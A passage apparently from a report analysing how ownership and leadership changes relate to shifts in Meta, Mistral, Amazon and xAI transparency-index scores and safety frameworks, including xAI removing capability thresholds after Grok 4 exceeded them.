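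Meta improved while Zuckerberg remained in control, so its ownership can't explain the change. At about the same time, Meta reorganised its AI leadership, replaced its safety framework, and moved from the open-weight Llama 4 to the closed Muse Spark as its flagship. The panel noticed a change in the company's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after the reorganisation. This fits the explanation that leaders' beliefs matter, although the move to a closed flagship could also have contributed.

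A company's disclosure can vary a lot under the same owner. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points in the transparency index, about half its total, and Mistral lost 37, more than two-thirds of its total. Stricter scoring probably explains some of this, because the index's team replaced more than half of the indicators and changed most of the others. But Amazon lost only two points under the same rules, so stricter scoring is unlikely to explain all of it.

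xAI's decline is harder to attribute to its new owner because there were signs of trouble well before SpaceX bought it. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite having promised to share its test results. Its draft safety framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded them. When xAI published the final framework in August, the thresholds were gone.
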